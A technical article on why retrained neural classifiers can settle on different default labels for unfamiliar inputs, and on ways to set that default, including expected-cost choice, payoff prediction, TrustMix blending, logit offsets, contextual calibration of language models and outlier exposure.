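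In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. In training, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, like "(())". Every false string failed both conditions. A network could therefore label every training string correctly either by comparing the two counts or by checking the nesting.

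The OOD set contained 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but improper nesting, such as "())(". A network that only counts parentheses labels all of them true, and a network that checks nesting labels all of them false. All 270 transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings. On the OOD set, 66 of them labelled every string true, while 28 labelled at least 90% of the strings false, so the dominant class differed between models.

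Li and colleagues trained models for each combination of settings with five initialisations and three data orders (the sequences in which training examples arrive). To compare these fairly, they measured how much the OOD results varied across three initialisations and across three data orders. The two factors had about the same influence. Either one could change the share of OOD strings labelled false by more than 90 percentage points, enough to reverse the dominant class.

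Architecture also affected which class dominated. Of the 66 networks that labelled everything true, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. The number of attention heads per layer had no significant effect. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, always labelled more than 60% of the OOD strings false.

Weight decay made the outcome more consistent. One-layer transformers trained with it always learned to count, while two-layer transformers moved further toward nesting. Stronger regularisation may therefore make the same class dominate in more runs, but that class may not be the one the designer wants.

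The dominant class can also depend on the checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. Networks that came to rely on nesting often did so long after they had become accurate on familiar strings. Two checkpoints from one run can therefore have almost the same test accuracy but different dominant classes.

On OOD strings, 18 of the 30 one-layer transformers trained without weight decay used a third rule, labelling a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. None of those trained with weight decay did. The rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, so an accurate network can't be relying on it for familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest it is a remnant of early training that later learning suppressed only on familiar inputs. It shows that training can correct a behaviour on familiar inputs and leave it in place elsewhere, although this rule was learned and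 so isn't a surviving initial guessing bias.

Li and colleagues could partly predict the OOD labels by inspecting the networks on familiar strings. They checked whether any attention head, the part of a transformer that selects which tokens to use, tracked nesting. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% labelled most OOD strings false. The method missed about a third of the networks that labelled most OOD strings false.

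Two plausible rules give different labels for these strings, whereas noise may carry little usable signal. Evidence about how retraining affects the labels given to noise is much weaker. In *TyXe BNN predicts white noise with high certainty*, a post on the forum for the programming library Pyro, VSDV describes an MNIST classifier that labelled most white noise as 3. Changing the architecture changed the dominant class, for example to 8. The classifier was a Bayesian neural network, which samples new weights for each prediction. Most samples still agreed on the label, so sampling around one trained solution is not a substitute for retraining.

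### How often individual predictions change

Researchers have measured the effect of retraining much more thoroughly on familiar inputs. The usual measure is churn, the fraction of inputs to which two networks give different labels. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained ten networks on each of five datasets, with the same architecture and training data for every run on a dataset. All the results below are for ordinary, in-distribution test pictures. (iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals.)

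| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 94.0% | 5.7% |
| SVHN | LeNet5 | 87.2% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-v2-50 | 76.0% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 73.3% | 26.8% |
| iNaturalist | ResNet-v2-50 | 61.0% | 27.0% |

Churn on familiar pictures can't exceed the sum of the two networks' error rates, because two correct predictions always agree. For the CIFAR-10 networks, this limit is about 12%. The limit doesn't apply to noise, where churn is 100% if one network labels every input "cat" and the other labels every input "bird".

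Churn alone doesn't always show whether two networks have the same dominant class. If they do, with dominance shares $D_1$ and $D_2$, their churn is at most $(1 - D_1) + (1 - D_2)$. If their dominant classes differ, their churn is at least $D_1 + D_2 - 1$. With shares of 0.9, churn is at most 20% in the first case and at least 80% in the second. With shares of 0.5, both bounds allow any amount of churn, so you still need the label counts.

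To find the causes of churn, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 while holding different sources of randomness fixed. On CPUs, churn was 7.96% when everything varied. Fixing only the initial weights reduced it to 5.74%, while fixing only the data order and augmentation barely changed it, to 7.87%. Fixing both reduced it to zero.

Data order still matters, since the 5.74% arose when only data order and augmentation varied. Either source alone can therefore cause most of the churn. This is consistent with the parentheses result, although initialisation has a somewhat larger effect here.

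Churn was still 3.7% when the only remaining source of variation was the graphics processor (GPU), which can round the same calculation slightly differently each time. In this experiment, the weights of otherwise identical runs diverged within 100 steps. Saving the random seed may therefore not be enough to reproduce a network's dominant class.

### Reducing churn

Bhojanapalli and colleagues reduced churn by training two networks together, penalising differences between their predicted probabilities, and then keeping only one. Churn fell from 5.72% to 4.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.22% to 11.45% on ImageNet, and accuracy rose slightly. The penalty applies only to training images, so agreement on noise would be a side effect, and they didn't test for it.

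Retraining often involves new data as well as new random numbers. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied this on nine chemistry datasets, including one for predicting whether a molecule can enter the brain. They trained each network on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the training set. Two such networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. On the three most imbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common one.

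They compared several ways to make the labels more stable:

| Method | Effect on churn |
|---|---|
| Averaging five networks trained on the same sample | no consistent reduction |
| Averaging a network's weights over the second half of training | no consistent reduction |
| Averaging predictions over random dropout of features | no consistent reduction |
| Averaging five networks trained on different samples (bagging) | 40–54% lower |
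| Training two networks on different samples with a penalty for disagreement, then averaging them | median of 65% lower |

The last method, twin-bootstrap, lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and needs careful tuning. A penalty strength that worked for small networks trained from scratch lowered a pretrained ResNet-50's accuracy on a bird dataset by 26 points, while a much weaker penalty preserved its accuracy and still reduced churn.

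All the main results are for in-distribution molecules, and Prastalo and Jablonka say that stability under distribution shift needs to be measured separately. Averaging may not stabilise the dominant class on inputs with almost no signal, because the ensemble's output would then be roughly the average of the constant outputs of its members. If each run favours a class at random, averaging shrinks the dominant class's lead, but which class leads is still just as random. Two separately trained ensembles could therefore have different dominant classes as often as two single networks do. Averaging would help only if the runs tended to favour the same class.

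### Isolating each source of instability

You can find out why a dominant class changed by changing one factor at a time and recounting the labels on the same OOD inputs. Comparing architectures or settings requires training several seeds of each, because with only one network for each, a difference could come from the seed alone.

| Source | What to change | What to keep the same | Existing evidence |
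|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Initialisation seed | Data, data order, augmentation and settings, on deterministic hardware | In-distribution churn; OOD labels for parentheses |
| Data order | Shuffling seed | Initial weights, data, augmentation and settings, on deterministic hardware | OOD labels for parentheses; in-distribution churn when augmentation also varies |
| Hardware | Nothing; repeat the run on a GPU | All seeds, data and settings | In-distribution churn |
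| Training sample | Examples drawn for training | Seeds and settings | In-distribution churn for molecules |
| Architecture | Depth, activation, pooling or position of normalisation | Data and training settings, with the same set of seeds | OOD labels for parentheses; single networks on noise |
| Weight decay | Strength of weight decay | Architecture and data, with the same set of seeds | OOD labels for parentheses |
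| Checkpoint | Point at which training stops | The training run | OOD labels for parentheses |

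## Choosing the default class and setting it without outlier data

Retraining can change the dominant class, so a designer who cares how the network labels unfamiliar inputs has to choose a default output and make the network produce it. The four main options are to predict one of the existing classes, to abstain (give no label and pass the input to a person or a slower test), to give every class the same probability, or to give each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training labels.

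### Choosing by expected cost

A reasonable way to choose is to compare the expected cost of each action $a$:

$$\text{cost}(a) = \sum_y P(y)\, C(a, y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the fraction of unfamiliar inputs with condition $y$, and $C(a, y)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ when the true condition is $y$.

Take a clinic where a network labels photographs of skin "harmless" or "melanoma", a dangerous cancer. Some photographs are too blurred for the network to use. Suppose that 90% of these show a harmless mole, 5% show a melanoma and 5% show something the network has no class for, such as an infected bite. With some invented costs, the comparison looks like this:

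| Default | Harmless (90%) | Melanoma (5%) | Something else (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harmless" | 0 | 200 | 20 | 11 |
| "melanoma" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4.75 |
| abstain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Harmless" is the worst default, even though it is correct for nine photographs in ten, because missing one melanoma is as bad as making 40 unnecessary referrals. Abstaining is the best default. If nobody is available to look at the photographs, "melanoma" is a better default than "harmless" as long as more than about 2% of the blurred photographs show a melanoma.

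The penalty for abstaining depends on how often the classifier abstains. A doctor can easily review a few photographs a day, but a fogged lens might produce hundreds. If the backlog pushed the penalty for abstaining above 4.75, "melanoma" would become the best default.

The calculation should use the class frequencies of the unfamiliar inputs, which differ between families of input. The training frequencies may be a poor guide to them, especially if the developers balanced the training set artificially. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that every label is wrong for an input of an unknown class. A default label can only limit the harm from such inputs, so abstaining looks better the more of them there are.

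The consequences of outputting equal probabilities or label frequencies depend on how the rest of the system uses them. Suppose the training set is 95% harmless and 5% melanoma. If the system takes the most probable class, the label frequencies lead to "harmless", the choice with the highest expected cost. Equal probabilities produce a tie, which tiny differences will decide. If the system instead chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, it abstains in both cases. The expected costs of "harmless", "melanoma" and abstaining are 10, 4.75 and 2 with the label frequencies, and 100, 2.5 and 2 with equal probabilities.

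The classic version of this rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a loss of $\varepsilon$ to abstaining. With these losses, it is best to label an input only if the probability of its most likely class is above $1 - \varepsilon$. Liang and colleagues point out that the rule requires the true probabilities, which are hard to obtain in practice. Softmax outputs are a substitute, and probably a worse one on unfamiliar inputs.

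### A loss whose constant answer is the safe one

Designers can also account for the consequences of each action during training. They train the network to predict the reward for each possible action instead of the class, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is then the average reward of each action over the training set. If the network's predictions move toward the OCS on unfamiliar inputs, the system will tend to choose the action with the highest average reward.

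Kang and colleagues tested this with payoffs of +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten balanced classes, the OCS is −3.5 for each class, which is below the 0 for abstaining, so the network abstains by default. It is trained without unfamiliar inputs, and without the pictures labelled "abstain" that a trained abstention class would need.

They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, with the same shifts as before. For comparison, they used an ordinary cross-entropy classifier and what they call an oracle. The oracle is also an ordinary classifier, but they used the shifted test data to correct its confidence and made it abstain when that confidence was below the best threshold. With these payoffs, naming a class with probability $p$ has an expected payoff of $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$, so the threshold is 0.8.

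On familiar inputs, all three received about the same payoff. As the shift grew, the payoff predictor and the oracle abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. Under strong shifts, the payoff predictor therefore received a much higher payoff than the ordinary classifier, and its payoff was much closer to the oracle's than to the ordinary classifier's.

The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, though, because abstaining is never the correct answer in its training data, so it couldn't learn to abstain. A fairer baseline would be the same classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.8 and no correction from the shifted data. Its confidence also falls as its output approaches 0.1 for every class, so it would abstain more often. The experiment is good evidence that the loss can change the default, but it doesn't show whether predicting payoffs works better than a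 simple threshold. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not as good as the best existing ones for classification with an option to abstain, and that they aimed to show how the OCS affects decisions.

Another likely advantage of predicting payoffs is that abstaining's lead of 3.5 is too large for small differences in the constants to reverse. Under cross-entropy, such differences can decide between balanced classes, because those classes are nearly tied.

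However, the gap depends on the class frequencies. A class that makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the training set has an average payoff of $5\pi - 4$, which is positive if $\pi$ is above 0.8. For a class with 90% of the examples, the payoff is 0.5, so the OCS is to name that class rather than abstain. Abstaining would become the default again only if the penalty for a wrong label were above 9. With imbalanced data, the OCS is therefore worth working out before training.

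The same approach should also work for making an existing class the default, but this is an extrapolation, because Kang and colleagues tested only abstention. In the skin example, if 95% of the training photographs are harmless, the average cost is 10 for answering "harmless", 4.75 for "melanoma" and 2 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these costs would default to abstaining, or to "melanoma" if it had no option to abstain. Without that option, the labels of some familiar photographs would also change. A photograph with a 10% chance of melanoma would be labeled "melanoma", which is the right decision given those costs, because the expected cost is 4.5 for that label and 20 for "harmless".

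This works only if the output moves toward the OCS. Some noise instead produces long feature vectors and a confident label, and then the average payoffs matter little. The experiments also didn't include noise or unknown objects.

### Blending in a stated fallback

A designer can avoid relying on this drift by imposing the default from outside. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, leave the trained network unchanged and blend its output with a fallback distribution $p_0$ that the user specifies:

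$$p(y \mid x) = T(x)\, p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - T(x)\big)\, p_0(y \mid x)$$

The trust $T(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an OOD score $D(x)$, which is larger for stranger inputs:

$$T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g(D(x))}}$$

The function $g$ is a very small neural network with only positive weights, so it never decreases as the score rises. Trust therefore never increases with the score, and it approaches zero as the score grows without limit.

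Suppose the fallback for the skin classifier is 0.9 for "melanoma" and 0.1 for "harmless", and the network gives a blurred photograph a 0.7 probability of being harmless. The blend favours "melanoma" once trust falls below 0.67. If the network's probability for "harmless" is 0.99 instead, trust has to fall below 0.45. Overruling a confident wrong label therefore requires a higher OOD score.

With an ordinary OOD detector and a fixed rule, such as "label every flagged photograph melanoma", trust drops from 1 to 0 at a threshold instead of falling gradually. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar photographs, the other 5% are labeled melanoma whatever they show.

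A fallback has to favour a class to control the label. If it gives every class equal probability, it adds the same amount to each, so the most probable class stays the same and only the confidence falls. For example, if a network labels all noise "cat", blending its probabilities with an even distribution leaves the dominance share at 1 for any trust above zero.

Ziomek and colleagues mainly use the Mahalanobis distance as the score, averaged over several layers. It measures how far an input's features lie from the training average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. They fit $g$ on held-out familiar data alone, which is possible because some familiar inputs are stranger than others and the network tends to do worse on the stranger ones. When they removed the highest-scoring examples from this data, results on shifted data were usually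 much worse than when they removed the same number at random.

However, the score predicts failure better on some datasets than on others. Its rank correlation with the network's loss was between 0.32 and 0.40 on three image classification datasets, but only 0.08 on a dataset about the engine power of ships.

The classifiers were tested on images with the strongest level of corruption. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant.

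| Network and data | Unchanged | Temperature scaling | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.192 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.021 |

TrustMix has the lowest error in both rows, but its lead over temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 and its lead over the unchanged network on ImageNet are within the statistical uncertainty. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the energy score, which uses only the logits, made little difference for the vision transformer but raised the error of a ResNet-152 from 0.069 to 0.103.

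On ImageNet, the fallback alone never predicted better than the network, even for the inputs with the highest scores, so switching to it completely would have lost useful information. For a network that estimates age from photographs of faces in the UTKFace dataset, the fallback was far better than the network, and blending cut the average loss on corrupted faces from 8.36 to 1.57. On the same dataset, impulse noise had moved the outputs of Kang and colleagues' network away from the OCS. A stated fallback may therefore help when a network's outputs don't drift toward the OCS on their own.

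These results concern confidence and likelihood, and Ziomek and colleagues did not count how many inputs received each label. For classifiers, they blend the model's logits, rather than its probabilities, with a fallback. The standard fallback uses the mean and spread of each logit over the training set, so every input with a high enough score gets nearly the same output and therefore the same label. On balanced data the mean logits may be almost equal, and the standard settings would then create a dominant class that nobody chose. To make a particular class dominant, a user has to raise its mean logit in the fallback.

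Ziomek and colleagues name the choice of fallback as the main limitation, since a bad fallback makes predictions worse under a large shift. The method also depends on the score, because blending will hardly change the labels of unfamiliar inputs that score no higher than ordinary pictures.

### Shifting the logits by a constant

The easiest method is to add a constant $\delta$ to the logit of the target class. This multiplies the odds of the target against every other class by $e^{\delta}$. An input gets the target label whenever the target's original logit is less than $\delta$ below the highest one.

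The rule is the same for familiar inputs. In the earlier three-class example, class 2 leads class 3 by 0.13 when the features are zero. Suppose we want class 3 as the default, and familiar inputs have features of length 6 that can point in any direction.

| Offset on class 3 | Unfamiliar inputs certain to get class 3 | Familiar inputs that change label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | those with features of almost zero length | 0.4% |
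| 1.9 | those with features of length 1 or less | 6% |

If the constants alone decide the label, a tiny offset is enough and does almost no harm. When unfamiliar inputs produce a real signal, the offset must be larger and does more harm. For the MNIST network with 91% confidence on noise, changing the label of typical noise would take an offset larger than about 4.5, which multiplies the target's odds by more than 90. That offset would also relabel a familiar digit to which the network gives a probability of 0.98 for the correct class and 0.02 for the target, since those odds are only 49 to 1.

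No choice of $\delta$ avoids this, because an offset treats an unfamiliar input the same way as a familiar one with the same gap. Blending can tell them apart because it also uses an OOD score. The harm from an offset is easy to measure in advance by running the network on ordinary validation pictures and counting those where the target's logit trails the highest one by between zero and $\delta$. Liang and colleagues use a related quantity, the gap between the two highest logits, to decide when a classifier should abstain. They prefer raw logits because softmax-based scores are sensitive to the overall scale of the logits.

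Some of the changed labels may be improvements. In the skin example, a missed melanoma is 40 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so the clinic should refer a familiar photograph whenever the odds of melanoma are better than 1 to 40. This corresponds to an offset of $\ln 40$, or about 3.7. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the clinic should apply that offset to familiar photographs even if it never receives an unfamiliar one, and only a larger offset makes decisions on familiar photographs worse.

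### Measuring the offset with an empty input

Researchers who use language models as classifiers have a quick way to estimate such an offset. The user writes a prompt with a few labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", and adds a new review without a label. The model's prediction is whichever of the two words it assigns the higher probability of coming next. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that the accuracy of these predictions can be very unstable. With a small version of GPT-3 and four example reviews, reordering the examples could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

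They traced the instability to a bias towards labels that are common in the prompt, appear near its end, or were frequent words in the training text. This bias usually causes a simple shift in the model's probabilities. In one case the model labelled far too many reviews positive, but raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%.

Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates the shift by replacing the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give both labels a probability of 0.5, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618. The method divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input:

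$$\text{score}_k = \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\text{empty})}$$

A review with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 then scores $0.60/0.618 = 0.97$ for "Positive" and $0.40/0.382 = 1.05$ for "Negative", so its label changes to "Negative". Dividing the probabilities this way subtracts a constant from the log-odds, here $\ln(0.618/0.382)$, or 0.48. Contextual calibration is therefore a logit offset that takes one extra run of the model to estimate. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs in their experiments: "N/A", a mask token and an empty string.

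Calibration often raised accuracy substantially. For the full-size GPT-3, accuracy at sorting news articles by topic without any examples rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. For the small version, accuracy on film reviews with eight examples rose from 54.0% to 82.0%. In a few cases accuracy fell slightly. The gain also depended on the empty input. On film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

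Contextual calibration removes the default by making the empty input an exact tie. To set a default instead, one could multiply the calibrated scores by the probabilities wanted for the empty input. If we wanted "N/A" to come out as 80% "Negative" in the example above, a review would need an original "Positive" probability of more than 0.866 to be labeled "Positive", compared with 0.618 under plain calibration. Reviews between these thresholds would change from "Positive" to "Negative", which is the usual drawback of an offset. The calibration studies described here did not test this variant.

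*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) later showed that an empty input isn't always neutral. When the task is to judge whether one text follows from another, setting both texts to "N/A" makes them match, so the model leans toward "yes". Dividing by the model's probabilities for this input then adds a new bias.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that a model can have a strong default for one kind of meaningless input and none for another, which is closer to the problem with families of OOD input. They used GPT-J, an openly available language model, to label tweets "hate" or "neutral". Given random English words, it favored neither label. Given random words from the tweets themselves, it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95. An offset measured on the wrong kind of input will therefore not correct the default.

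They therefore recommend using random words from the task's own texts as the empty input. The table shows average macro-F1 scores on three tweet datasets. Macro-F1 weights each class equally and has a maximum of 100.

| Model and number of examples | No calibration | Contextual calibration | Random words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
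| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

The right offset also changes with the prompt. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses this problem, noting that when each query comes with its own examples, estimating the bias anew every time can take too much computation, while ignoring the changes lowers accuracy. Guo and Yuan (2026) give an example in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. When the labels "cat" and "dog" alternated in the prompt, one model answered "cat" for 82% to 100% of queries. When they grouped the same examples by label, it answered "dog" for at least 83%. An offset estimated for the first prompt would have made the bias in the second one worse.

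Guo and Yuan tested five models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, on 20 pairs of label words. They looked for collapse, where a model gives nearly every query the same label. The queries were ordinary sentences, so this is evidence about familiar inputs. They compared several corrections on 45 collapsed cases. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed as an alternative, uses the average output over a batch of real test inputs instead of the output for an empty input. It restored an even balance of labels in all 45 cases, but restored accuracy in only 36.

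A single constant rebalanced every case, which suggests that the collapse came from a fixed offset, much like the model constants in an image classifier. In the other nine cases, the outputs carried no information about the query once the offset was removed, so the labels were balanced but no more accurate than guesses. Batch calibration would probably also spread a batch of noise images over the classes. This would remove the dominant class, which is the wrong result for a designer who wants all the noise images in one class.

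## Training with an auxiliary loss that names the target class

A logit offset moves familiar and unfamiliar inputs by the same amount. A designer who can collect some unfamiliar inputs in advance can instead train the network to give them the target label. Researchers usually call these training examples outliers and keep the term OOD data for the inputs that the network meets after training. The training adds a second term, the auxiliary loss, to the ordinary one:

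$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\sum_k t_k \ln p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the average cross-entropy on training pictures $x$ with labels $y$. The second is the average cross-entropy between a target distribution $t$, which the designer chooses, and the network's output on outliers $x'$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count.

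This approach goes back to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They wanted to make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, so they trained classifiers to give every class the same probability on outliers. But the loss works with any target distribution. For a classifier with four classes that make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the training set, the main options are:

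| Target | $t$ |
|---|---|
| One existing class (here class 4) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Equal probabilities | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Label frequencies | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the label frequencies as an option for imbalanced data. That would make the most common class the default, which in the skin example is "harmless", the answer with the highest expected cost. When the target is one existing class, each outlier is simply an extra training picture with that class's label and a weight of $\lambda$. (The target can also be a new class added for the purpose.)

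### What one training step does

The logarithm of a softmax probability is $\ln p_k = z_k - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Since the entries of $t$ sum to 1, the auxiliary loss on one outlier is

$$\lambda\Big(\ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k t_k z_k\Big)$$

The derivative of the first part with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and that of the second is $t_k$, so the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial z_k} = \lambda\,(p_k - t_k)$$

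Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction. It therefore raises the logit of every class whose probability is below its target and lowers the others. Suppose the network gives an outlier probabilities of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). With $\lambda = 1$, the gradients are:

| Target | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Class 4 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, −0.9) |
| Equal probabilities | (0.45, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15) |
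| Label frequencies | (0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0) |

If the optimiser could subtract the gradient directly from the logits at each step, the probabilities of classes 1 and 4 would change as follows.

| Step | Target class 4: class 1, class 4 | Equal probabilities: class 1, class 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.32 | 0.56, 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.26, 0.56 | 0.46, 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.16, 0.70 | 0.39, 0.20 |

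With class 4 as the target, the label changes at the second step. With equal probabilities as the target, the confidence falls steadily but the label is still class 1.

### Why equal probabilities leave the label open

A real optimiser changes weights that all pictures share, so a step for one outlier also moves the logits of others, and the leading class can change by accident. But the loss doesn't favour any particular leader, and a small lead barely raises it. In the earlier ten-class example, where cat gets every label with a probability of only 0.12, the auxiliary loss would be 0.002 above its minimum, which adds 0.001 to the total loss at $\lambda = 0.5$.

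Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) report a related problem in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. An early version of their loss lowered only the highest class probability on each outlier. They found that this probability kept changing from one epoch to the next because, they explain, lowering one class's probability raises others, so a different class can become the most probable. Their final version pushes all the probabilities toward an even split at once. That makes training steadier, but it doesn't determine which class ends up with a slightly higher probability than the rest.

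A compromise is to give the target class only modestly more probability than the others. With four classes and $t = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4)$, a network that matches $t$ labels every outlier class 4 with a confidence of 0.4, so a detector that looks for low confidence can still flag the outliers. The logit for class 4 exceeds the others by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, far more than the accidental gaps in the cat example. This follows from the loss, but none of the experiments below used such a target.

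### The effect on familiar pictures

Some inputs could come from either source. For a given input, let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be its densities among the training pictures and the outliers, which measure how common such inputs are in each. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for a training picture that looks like this. The input's contribution to the total loss is

$$-\sum_k \big(p_{\text{in}}\, q_k + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}\, t_k\big)\ln p_k$$

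As in the derivation of the optimal constant solution (OCS), the loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms:

$$p_k^* = \frac{p_{\text{in}}\, q_k + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}\, t_k}{p_{\text{in}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}}$$

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved this for equal probabilities, and the same argument works for other targets. If the target is one existing class with true probability $q$, its best probability is

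$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}\, q + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}}$$

Suppose the target class is "melanoma" and a familiar skin photograph has a 5% chance of showing one. If such photographs are a fifth as common among the outliers as in the training set, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the network gives "melanoma" a probability of $(0.05 + 0.1)/1.1$, or about 0.14. "Harmless" is still the most probable label, but the network now overstates the risk of melanoma nearly threefold.

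A logit offset of $\ln 3$ would have the same effect on this photograph, but it would also triple the odds of melanoma on every other photograph. The auxiliary loss doesn't change the prediction for a photograph if the outliers include nothing like it. In this respect it resembles the blend of Ziomek and colleagues. Its formula also has the same form, with $p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}} + \lambda p_{\text{out}})$ as the trust, but the network has to learn the trust from the outliers.

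The table shows how the side effect grows with $\lambda$. The middle column is for the photograph above. The last column gives the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ at which a two-class network would change the label of a photograph with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of "melanoma" | Ratio at which the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
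| 1 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Clear-cut pictures therefore keep their label unless they are common among the outliers, while ambiguous ones change more easily. If the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the label changes at a ratio of 0.2 when $\lambda = 0.5$. With a softer target of $t = (0.4, 0.6)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, the gap between the two classes shifts by only a fifth as much, so the label changes at a ratio five times as high. A target with equal probabilities adds the same amount to both classes and never changes their order.

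In-distribution pictures in the outlier data make this worse. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) notes that outlier data normally needs cleaning to remove them, and it models an uncleaned set as a mixture of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. If a tenth of the outliers are in-distribution pictures, then $p_{\text{out}}$ is at least $0.1\,p_{\text{in}}$ for every in-distribution picture. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the target class then gets a probability of at least 0.048 even on in-distribution pictures that look nothing like that class.

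These figures describe a network that minimises the loss perfectly. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that real training may approach this solution very slowly, or tend toward other solutions because of the network's design.

### Inputs unlike any outlier

The formula does not apply to an input that is absent from both the training data and the outliers, since the loss doesn't depend on the output there. The OOD inputs that a network receives in use may differ from its outliers, as *ATOM* (2020) stresses. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes outlier data as a surrogate for real OOD data, and says that researchers generally expect good results on unseen OOD data.

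There is a reason to think that naming one class would carry over to some unseen inputs. The auxiliary loss changes the OCS, because the best constant output now has to suit the outliers too. With balanced classes and one of ten as the target, the OCS gives the target a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the optimal constant solution (OCS) gives the target class a probability of 0.40 and each other class 0.067, so the target's logit is higher than the others by $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. If the signal from an unfamiliar input fades and the network's constants stay near the OCS, as Kang and colleagues found for ordinary training, the network should output the target label even if the input resembles none of the training outliers. If the auxiliary loss instead trains toward equal probabilities, the OCS still gives every class the same probability.

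But a network can also satisfy the loss by learning a feature that only the training outliers have, much as detectors of AI-generated images learned to recognise one generator's traces. An unfamiliar input without that feature would then get the same label as it would have without the auxiliary loss. No study has compared these two outcomes for a named target class, although experiments on detection show which outliers tend to help a network learn something general.

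### What Outlier Exposure achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned most of their trained image classifiers for ten epochs, with equal class probabilities as the target for outliers and $\lambda = 0.5$. For classifiers trained on small pictures, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, minus the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For the larger pictures in Tiny ImageNet and Places365, they used ImageNet's roughly 22,000 categories, excluding the standard 1,000.

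They then tested a detector that flags low-confidence inputs. The table gives the share of familiar pictures that it wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. The figures are averages over ten runs and several sets of OOD inputs that the networks hadn't seen in training.

| Training data | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
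| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
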